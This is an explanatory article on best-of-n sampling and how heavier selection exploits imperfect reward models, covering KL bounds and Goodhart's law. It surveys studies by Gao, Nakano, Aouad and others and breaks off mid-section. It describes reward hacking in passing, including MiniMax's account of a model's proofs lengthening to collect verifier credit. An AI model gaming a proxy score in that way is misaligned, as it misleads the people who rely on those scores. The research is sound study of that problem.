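# Best-of-n sampling and search budget: how more selection exploits an imperfect reward model

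## What is best-of-n sampling, and what can go wrong with it?

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program draws n answers to the same prompt, a second model or a checking program scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The method often works well, but the score only approximates the quality that the user wants. Drawing more answers raises the chance that one of them is excellent, and also the chance that one of them gets an excellent score for reasons other than its quality.

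### The base policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its T tokens:

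π(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

For a given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, so two runs usually give different texts. Sampling settings change this distribution. The best known is temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. The *base policy* is the model together with its sampling settings. Many papers call this the "reference policy" or "reference model".

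### Reward models and verifiers

A *reward model* gives an answer a numerical score. It is usually a language model too, except that its last layer outputs a single number where an ordinary model outputs probabilities for the next token. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, described a typical recipe. WebGPT was an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. The researchers showed people two of its answers to the same question and asked which one they preferred. They collected about 21,500 of these comparisons and trained the reward model on around 16,000 of them. Training adjusts the score r until the difference between two scores predicts the human choice:

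P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If one response scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that it will be preferred about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, that rises to about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

A *verifier* judges whether an answer, or a step towards it, is correct, so it suits tasks that have a right answer. Some verifiers are ordinary programs, such as a suite of unit tests that runs a piece of code on fixed inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Others are trained models. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a "critic" trained to predict, from the record of a coding agent's run, whether the run succeeded, as determined by unit tests. MiniMax's *MaxProof*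 describes a verifier for mathematical proofs that lists the errors in a proof and then chooses one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". During training, 70% of its reward came from matching the known errors and 30% from the verdict, so a lucky guess at the verdict earned little.

One can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model to grade the candidates. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to grade attempts at a task on a 20-point scale, then averaged the grades, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They did this because a judge that outputs only its most likely grade often gives two attempts the same one (27% of the time on their coding benchmark). Any verifier that outputs a number can rank candidates, so it can fill the role of a reward model in best-of-n.

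Reward models and test suites are both proxies. A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to answers unlike those in its training data. The people who made the comparisons can also be wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n that even human preferences can fail to measure what matters. A test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of.

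Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the verifier that Kwok and colleagues tested scored the successful one higher in 73% to 78% of cases, depending on the settings, compared with 50% by chance. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports scores from the same grading method, with a newer model as the grader, for 180 runs on 36 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the 180 scores were between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the best and second-best runs was 0.049, so a small scoring error can change which run is selected.

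Scoring errors can also systematically favor one kind of answer. MiniMax found this when it trained an earlier model against a simpler verifier. The share of proofs that scored high with the training verifier but low with an independent scorer rose from 2.9% to 8.0%, and the proofs nearly tripled in length. MiniMax's explanation is that longer proofs are more likely to contain phrases that earn credit under the grading scheme. This happened in training, but the preference for length is in the verifier, so it would presumably also bias selection among finished answers.

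The *proxy reward* is the score that the selection maximizes. The *true reward* is the quality that one wants. Because human judgements are expensive, some experiments replace the true reward with a stronger model, whose score is called the *gold reward*. For instance, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to imitate it.

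### The procedure and its appeal

Best-of-n, which some papers call rejection sampling or reranking, has three steps:

1. Draw n answers y₁, …, yₙ independently from the base policy.
2. Compute the proxy reward r(x, yᵢ) of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is the same as sampling from the base policy. The procedure doesn't change the model's weights or need access to them. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that rents an in-car assistant from another company. The manufacturer cannot retrain the assistant, but it can sample several replies and pick among them with a score built from its own customers' feedback.

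The n answers do not depend on each other, so a developer with enough hardware can generate them all at once. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) contrasts this parallel scaling with serial scaling, in which the model writes one much longer chain of reasoning, and describes the parallel approach as simple and easy to implement. Each answer that a user sees requires n generations and n scorings, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) points out that each additional sample helps less than the one before.

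Good selection can also improve results a lot, because models often solve a hard problem on some attempts and fail it on others. Kwok and colleagues pooled all the attempts on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks for AI agents, and calculated that a perfect selector would have found a successful attempt for 98.9% of the tasks.

WebGPT was an early demonstration that best-of-n sampling works. Nakano and colleagues started from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had learned to browse and answer questions by imitating human demonstrations. They tried to improve its answers with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and with best-of-64 sampling, using the same reward model for both. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model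 trained with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone.

The comparison was unequal because best-of-64 used about 64 times as much computation on each answer. The researchers also gave other possible reasons for the result. With 64 attempts, the system visited many more web pages and could judge them with hindsight, and reinforcement learning needs careful tuning that best-of-n doesn't. The reward model had also trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit. For a fixed computation budget, the researchers found it efficient to use some selection "but not too much". They expected their method for predicting human preference, which worked up to n = 64, to become too optimistic at large enough n.

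Developers still select this way, at least when they want the highest possible score on a test. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the equivalent of 256 parallel samples and a learned scoring model. Anthropic did not include this mode in the released product. Later that year, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that the new model averaged 77.2% in single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It scored 82.0% when the company ran several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke existing tests, and let "an internal scoring model" choose among the rest. Part of that gain may come from the tests rather than the scoring model. MiniMax extends this approach by using a verifier's scores to choose which candidate proofs its model should revise in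 the next round.

### Goodhart's law in five answers

The standard name for what can go wrong is Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In best-of-n sampling, the measure is the proxy reward, and choosing the response with the highest score makes that reward a target.

Suppose a user asks, "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. How long is the journey, and how do you work it out?" The right answer is 3 hours 35 minutes. The base policy produces five answers. The reward model sensibly scores answers that show their working above those that don't, but it also rewards length and headings.

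| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: "About five hours", no working | 1 | 1 |
| B: 3 h 35 min, no working | 3 | 4 |
| C: 3 h 35 min, working hard to follow | 5 | 7 |
| D: 3 h 35 min, short and clear working | 7 | 10 |
| E: 4 h 35 min, a full page with numbered steps and a "verification" | 9 | 2 |

With n = 1, each answer is equally likely, and the expected true reward is (1 + 4 + 7 + 10 + 2) / 5 = 4.8.

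With n = 2 there are ten possible pairs. The reward model picks E in the four pairs that contain it, D in three, C in two and B in one. The expected true reward is (4 × 2 + 3 × 10 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 5.6, so selection has helped. The reward model picks the answer with the higher true reward in seven of the ten pairs.

With n = 5, the sample always includes all five answers, so best-of-n always picks E. The true reward is then 2, which is lower than with no selection.

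| n | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Someone who looked only at the proxy column would conclude that five samples are best. The reward model in this example ranks 70% of pairs correctly, so it is not unusually bad. That is close to the 73% to 78% above, though those figures count only pairs of one success and one failure. Its mistakes all involve the top-scoring answer, and the result depends more on that answer as n grows.

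This can also happen in real systems. When Schweisthal and colleagues ran best-of-n on school math problems, the proxy reward kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

The example is simplified in that it draws from a fixed pool of five answers without repeats, whereas a real base policy draws afresh each time and can produce the same answer twice. With repeats, the expected true reward falls more slowly as n grows but approaches the same value. If each draw is equally likely to give any of the five answers, the expected true reward is 5.44 for best-of-2 and 4.36 for best-of-5, since five draws miss the padded answer about a third of the time. At n = 20, they miss it about 1% of the time, and the expected true reward is 2.1.

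That place is the *argmax*, the output with the highest score among all possible outputs. Best-of-n finds only the highest-scoring output among those it drew. In the example the two soon coincide, because there are only five possible answers. For a real model they are very far apart. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, and an answer with a one-in-a-billion probability under the base policy takes about a billion draws, on average, to appear. A large n therefore moves the selected answers towards the argmax, but only through answers that the base policy is reasonably likely to write. The KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the base policy, grows slowly with n.

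## How much optimization does a given number of samples apply?

Best-of-64 takes four times as much compute as best-of-16, but it doesn't apply four times as much optimization in any obvious sense. Basic probability converts n into quantities that are easier to interpret, and almost none of the math depends on how good the reward model is.

### The quantile of the selected answer

For a given prompt, each answer the base policy might write has a quantile u between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a fresh answer from the base policy gets no higher a proxy reward. An answer at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base policy writes. If we assume for now that no two answers share a score and that every single answer is very improbable, the quantile of an answer sampled from the base policy is uniform between 0 and 1.

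Best-of-n returns an answer below quantile u only if all n draws fall below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ gives the density of the selected answer's quantile:

density at u = n · u^(n−1)

Under the base policy this density is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer at quantile u. With n = 16, an answer at the median becomes 2,048 times less likely, and only answers above the 83rd percentile become more likely. The factor is largest at the top of the ranking, where it equals n, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy.

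The selected answer's average quantile is n/(n+1). *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* shows that the corresponding average rank is exact when the n answers come from a finite pool of any size, and that tied scores can only lower it.

The average understates how much depends on the highest scores. At n = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of the ranking 47% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flaw in a reward model's top percentile can therefore determine the outcome of best-of-n while hardly changing the model's average accuracy, which is what reward model benchmarks usually report.

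### A limit for rare answers

Suppose the base policy produces some type of answer with probability p. Best-of-n can return an answer of this type only if at least one of the n draws is of this type, so the probability of selecting one is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p

If the base policy makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 answers, best-of-64 makes it at most 0.64% of the time. The rate reaches this limit when the reward model scores the mistake above everything else. The bound of n times the base policy's rate holds for any scorer, and Schweisthal and colleagues prove that it holds even when many answers have the same score.

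*Whether or Where?* applies the same inequality to flaws in a reward model. If a flaw affects only the top fraction δ of the ranking, it can change the expected true reward by at most n·δ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. A flaw in the top 0.01% therefore has little effect at n = 64, and someone who tests only small budgets will probably miss it.

### KL divergence

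The KL divergence combines all these changes in probability into one number. It is the average, over the answers that best-of-n selects, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed their probability. Since that factor is n·u^(n−1),

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u)

Under the density n·u^(n−1), log u averages −1/n. This gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In a 2022 OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao interpret it by considering a program that keeps drawing until an answer falls in some set. The program's KL divergence is −log of the set's probability, so drawing from the top 1/n of the ranking gives log n nats. Best-of-n does roughly the same thing but sometimes returns an answer from below the top 1/n, and for large n its KL divergence is about one nat lower.

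| n | KL (nats) | Average percentile of selected answer | Chance that it is in the top 1% | Highest possible chance of a 1-in-10,000 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94.1 | 15% | 0.16% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5 | 47% | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998 | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

After the first few samples, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. The first 64 samples give 3.2 nats, and doubling that takes about 1,550 samples. For rewards within a fixed range, the possible gain grows even more slowly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the square root of the KL divergence limits the improvement in expected true reward, and Gao and colleagues fitted their curves of true quality as functions of this square root.

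### Ties and short answers

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Papers had treated it as the exact value for years.

To see why, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible answer, ordered from lowest score to highest. Each segment is as wide as the answer's probability under the base policy. Best-of-n is equivalent to picking n random points in the interval and returning the answer whose segment contains the rightmost one. The formula gives the exact KL divergence for the position of that point, but from the answer we can recover only the point's segment. Discarding information can't increase a KL divergence, so the KL divergence for answers is at most the formula's value. The same argument covers ties if the program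 breaks them at random.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. For the train question above, which has five equally likely answers, best-of-20 with repeated draws has a KL divergence of 1.55 nats, compared with 2.05 from the formula, and the divergence can never exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats.

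For long answers the difference is usually negligible. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is off by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. For best-of-64 with no answer more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. The difference can be larger for short factual answers. In a few hand-picked examples with Google's Gemma 9B model, including "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose at around 20 samples. Pass/fail verifiers cause a similar problem because they produce many ties. If 10% of the base policy's answers pass, selecting with that verifier can't apply more than log 10, or 2.3 nats, of optimization at any n.

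The formula can err only by overstating how far best-of-n moves from the base policy, so in experiments that relied on it, the actual improvement per nat was at least as good as reported.

### How much does each nat buy?

As a model moves away from the base policy, it may lose abilities and habits that the score doesn't measure. Researchers therefore measure how much a method improves answers at a given KL divergence. One measure of improvement is the win rate, the probability that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the base policy. For best-of-n, the win rate is n/(n+1) if there are no ties, because each of the n + 1 independent answers is equally likely to score highest and best-of-n selects from n of them.

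*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where the constant c depends on the KL budget. Best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of this optimum at every n. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the best possible win rate is about 67.6% and best-of-2 achieves 66.7%.

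Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with a method that draws answers until one passes a score threshold. When both methods have a KL divergence of 3.2 nats, best-of-64 wins 98.5% of the time and the threshold method wins 97.9%. If the threshold method instead takes 64 draws on average, it wins more often than best-of-64, at 99.2%, but its KL divergence rises to 4.2 nats.

There are similar results for expected reward. The policy with the highest expected reward at a given KL divergence multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the optimization. This policy is also the ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, in an idealized model of text, best-of-n approaches this optimum as answers get longer, if n grows exponentially with their length.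 *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two policies for a single output. Their factors, n·u^(n−1) and e^(βr), match when the reward is proportional to log u.

All of these results measure improvement with the same reward used to select the samples. When the reward model is imperfect, best-of-n is a nearly optimal way to raise the proxy reward, but that does not necessarily raise the true reward.

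### The whole curve from one pool of samples

Finding out how the true reward changes with n requires measuring it at many values of n. The obvious method is to run best-of-n repeatedly at each value and grade the winners. At n = 1,000, each data point takes a thousand answers, and none of them help with other values of n.

Nakano and colleagues described a much cheaper method in an appendix to the WebGPT paper. They draw one pool of N answers, give each a proxy reward and an estimate of its true reward, and sort them from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. They then consider every possible subset of n answers. The answer at rank i wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, so it wins C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimated true reward of best-of-n is

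Σ [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] · R(i), summed over ranks i = n to N

where R(i) is the true reward of the answer at rank i. Every subset is a set of n independent draws from the base policy, so the estimate is correct on average. The same N graded answers give the whole curve from n = 1 to n = N. The table for the train question used exactly this calculation with N = 5. Gao and colleagues used this estimator for budgets of up to 60,000 samples.

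Tied scores need a small correction. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which applies best-of-n to image generation, gives each tied sample the average result of its tied group. This is equivalent to breaking ties at random. If the selector is perfect, the estimator becomes the standard one for coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the n samples is correct.

The method becomes less reliable as n approaches N. At n = N there is only one subset, so the estimate for each prompt rests on a single answer, and researchers have to average over many prompts. The method also can't estimate results for budgets beyond N. *Whether or Where?* proves that no finite pool can rule out a decline at larger budgets, because the flaw that causes it may be too rare to have appeared in the pool.

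Grading the whole pool can also be expensive when people do the grading. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one graded answer per prompt. They estimate that answer's quantile u by comparing its score with the scores of ungraded samples, then weight its reward by n·u^(n−1). They also use a second model to predict the rewards of the other answers and correct its errors with the graded ones, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. The weights can be as large as n, so the estimates are less precise when n is large.

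### Why KL can't compare different optimizers

Hilton and Gao reported that, in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to get that far. This comparison doesn't show that best-of-n with a few dozen samples is safely below the point where the true reward begins to fall, and they caution that "not all nats are equal."

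When Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same reward models, reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to later lower it. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the base policy, so that its KL divergence grows with log n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the last step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

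Some of that movement may be unrelated to reward. For example, training might teach a model to open every answer with a harmless phrase that the base policy uses once in a thousand answers. That alone adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, as much as best-of-2,700 sampling, without making the answers better or worse.

A policy can also have a small KL divergence from the base policy and still make some outputs far more likely. For example, a policy could copy the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise output one particular text, to which the base policy gives a probability of one in a billion. Its KL divergence would be only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. But it would make that text ten million times as likely, while best-of-2 could at most double its probability. The factor-n bound comes from the way best-of-n selects, so it doesn't necessarily hold for other optimizers with the same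 KL divergence.

For best-of-n, researchers can calculate the KL divergence from n, but for a trained model they have to estimate it from samples. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that answer length varied widely between trained models in ways that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. They also warn that a model trained with a penalty on the estimate may learn to exploit the estimate's errors.

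Gao and colleagues still found KL useful for comparisons within one method. For comparisons between methods, they suggest the proxy reward as another possible measure. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning gained less gold reward at first and then reached a higher peak.

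## How does true quality change as more samples are scored by a learned reward model?

For n in the thousands, measuring the curve takes thousands of graded answers per prompt, far more than people can grade, so Gao and colleagues used a gold model as the judge. Much of what researchers know about the curve's shape comes from their experiment and later work that copies its design.

### An experiment with an artificial truth

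The gold model was the six-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues ran the usual recipe with it in place of human labelers:

1. A base policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. In the main experiments this was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned from human demonstrations.
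2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and set 10% aside for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones did hardly better than chance, and the researchers left them out.)
4. They optimized answers against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward of the results.

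They shifted all scores so that the base policy's average answer gets 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation better than the average answer.

### The best-of-n curve

For best-of-n, the average gold reward followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. α sets how steeply quality rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The square root is a natural choice because, if answer quality is normally distributed and the scorer is perfect, the quality of the best answer grows roughly with √(log n), which is nearly linear in d. The β term measures how far the real curve falls below that line.

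The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so it peaks at

d = α / 2β

At that point the KL divergence is α²/4β² and the gold reward is α²/4β. The gold reward returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. True quality then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. The table compares this proxy with a worse one whose β is twice as large.

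| n | KL (nats) | Gold reward if β = 0.2 | Gold reward if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With β = 0.2, the curve is very flat near its peak. Best-of-64 gets 92% of the maximum gain, and best-of-60,000 does about as well, so drawing too many samples with this proxy mostly wastes compute. But the best n is extremely sensitive to the constants, because its logarithm grows with the square of α/β. Doubling β moves the peak from 1,400 samples to 12, and 1,400 samples then give no improvement over a single sample.

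An arch-shaped formula with two free constants can fit many gentle curves, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. The proxy reward rises almost linearly with d, but none of the formulas they tried fitted it well, and fits to small budgets underestimated it at larger ones.

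The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and the gold reward for a single prompt can change erratically as n grows. In one example from the paper, a small proxy with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, and it still won at n = 1,000. At n = 30,000, the winner was an answer about potholes. The proxy score rose with each new winner, from −0.19 for the first sample to 0.95.

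### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters, and each tenfold increase had a similar effect. β shrank as the models grew, so larger ones lost less quality under heavy selection. The trend was regular enough to predict peak quality from a reward model's size.

More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Larger proxies didn't need many fewer comparisons than small ones to pass this threshold, but Gao and colleagues note that other internal findings at OpenAI contradicted this, so it may be specific to their setup. Repeating the data didn't make up for having too little. Guessing gives a validation loss of about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the average loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to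 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

They also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and training data. Developers could then judge robustness from a number they already measure. The experiment gave only weak evidence for this. Validation loss is also an average, so it can miss the flaws in the top percentile of scores that matter most to best-of-n.

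Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter base policy with one of six billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from selection. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical, although the researchers had thought the larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner. The result is tentative because they tested only two sizes. If it holds, a better base policy doesn't change how much selection can be done against the same reward model before gold reward starts to fall.

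### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Against the same proxies, reinforcement learning produced a curve with a different shape:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm grows more slowly than d, so the curve bends down later and more gently. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried predicted the later part of the curve less well or needed an extra constant.

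As the previous section explained, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but true quality changed with proxy reward in a similar way for both methods, except that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had reported a similar result with human judges. When the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, people rated their outputs about equally, although the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved much further from the base policy.

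Developers often add a KL divergence penalty to reinforcement learning to prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. It had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

Human comparisons don't consistently favor best-of-n or reinforcement learning. In WebGPT, best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a framework for testing training methods with simulated human feedback, reinforcement learning did better. The starting model had a win rate of 44% with human judges, compared with 51% for best-of-16 and 55% for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues also used. The results are compatible, because best-of-16 applies only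 1.8 nats of optimization and may have stopped well short of its peak.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order has no effect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is therefore optimal for best-of-n at every n. If true quality falls as n increases, the reward model must be ranking some answers wrongly. Reinforcement learning differs from best-of-n at any budget, because a reward model with a perfect ranking can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

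### How much selection can a given amount of data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their account, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons that the proxy was trained on and K is the KL budget in nats. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit.

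They derive this in a simplified setting where every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of the responses is relevant, and the selector must choose among those.

The limit from K applies even to a perfect scorer. Staying within K nats of the base policy is roughly like drawing from the top e^(−K) of its answers. In a normal distribution, this slice lies about σ√(2K) above the mean for large K, and Aouad and colleagues prove that no selection within K nats can gain more than σ√(2K). Best-of-8,192 uses about 8 nats, so its limit is 4.0 standard deviations, and a perfect scorer would gain about 3.8.

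M limits the gain because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The selector therefore has information on roughly 2pM relevant responses. The highest of that many draws from a normal distribution is on average at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

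Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to these limits by picking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once. This uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. Selecting from this ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when both budgets are large. If the labels are noisy, one can rank the responses by the share of comparisons each wins. The errors average out as M grows, and the formula keeps the same form.

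The limit set by the amount of data grows very slowly, as the square root of a logarithm. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Based on this formula, Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget K of about log(pM). In best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the useful number of samples would grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

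To test the formula, they repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer and larger models. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from another Qwen3 model. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached.

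For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The same pattern appeared with larger proxies and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a close approximation of ideal reinforcement learning. Randomly changing about a third of the labels loosened the fit somewhat.

These results clearly rule out gains that grow like M or √M. They are less decisive about the exact formula, because log M and √(log M) have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M). Statistical tests favor √(log M) for the two larger proxies when the labels are free of noise.

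The explanation for the formula is also less well supported than the fit. The experiment used new test prompts, so best-of-n chose among answers that appeared in none of the comparisons. The proxies still improved the results because they had learned general features of good answers. The theory accounts for this learning only through a rough allowance in p.

Aouad and colleagues don't settle whether quality falls after the peak. They plot gold reward against n for the smallest proxy at four dataset sizes, but they analyze only the height of the peak, not whether the curves fall or level off after it. A recorded peak could even be at n = 8,192, the largest budget they tried, with quality still rising. In their theory, quality levels off. The proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so choosing an answer with a higher proxy reward never lowers the gold reward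 on average. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that systematically overrates some of its top-scoring answers.

### The gold model's own errors

The main weakness of both experiments is that the gold model is itself a model, so they measure only the errors that a proxy adds to the gold model's own. If the gold model overrates long answers, for example, proxies trained on its labels will overrate them too. Best-of-n then picks longer answers, the gold model gives them high scores, and the experiment records an improvement that no reader would notice.

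In the riddle above, the gold model scored the answer about potholes at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48. By the experiment's own measure, best-of-30,000 found a better answer than best-of-10.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't capture the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. They also warn that the results might not apply to real settings, for instance because reward models are strongly correlated with each other. In their experiment, the gold model and proxies also shared the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different families, which should reduce that correlation, but errors in the labels still carry over to the proxies. With real people as judges, the peak should be lower than these curves suggest, and it would probably come earlier.

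*AlpacaFarm* offers a rough check on how well improvements judged by a model carry over to human judges. It trained one model with PPO on feedback from simulated annotators. Human judges gave that model a win rate of 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%, while PPO with human feedback reached 55%. A version trained on more consistent labels from a single GPT-4 annotator reached 50%. Some of the shortfall probably comes from noise, since the simulated annotators were designed to disagree as much as people do.

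### What human judges found

The best human-judged curve predates the gold-model experiments. Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train models to summarize Reddit posts. They varied the strength of the KL penalty to produce models ranging from barely to heavily optimized, then asked labelers to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones.

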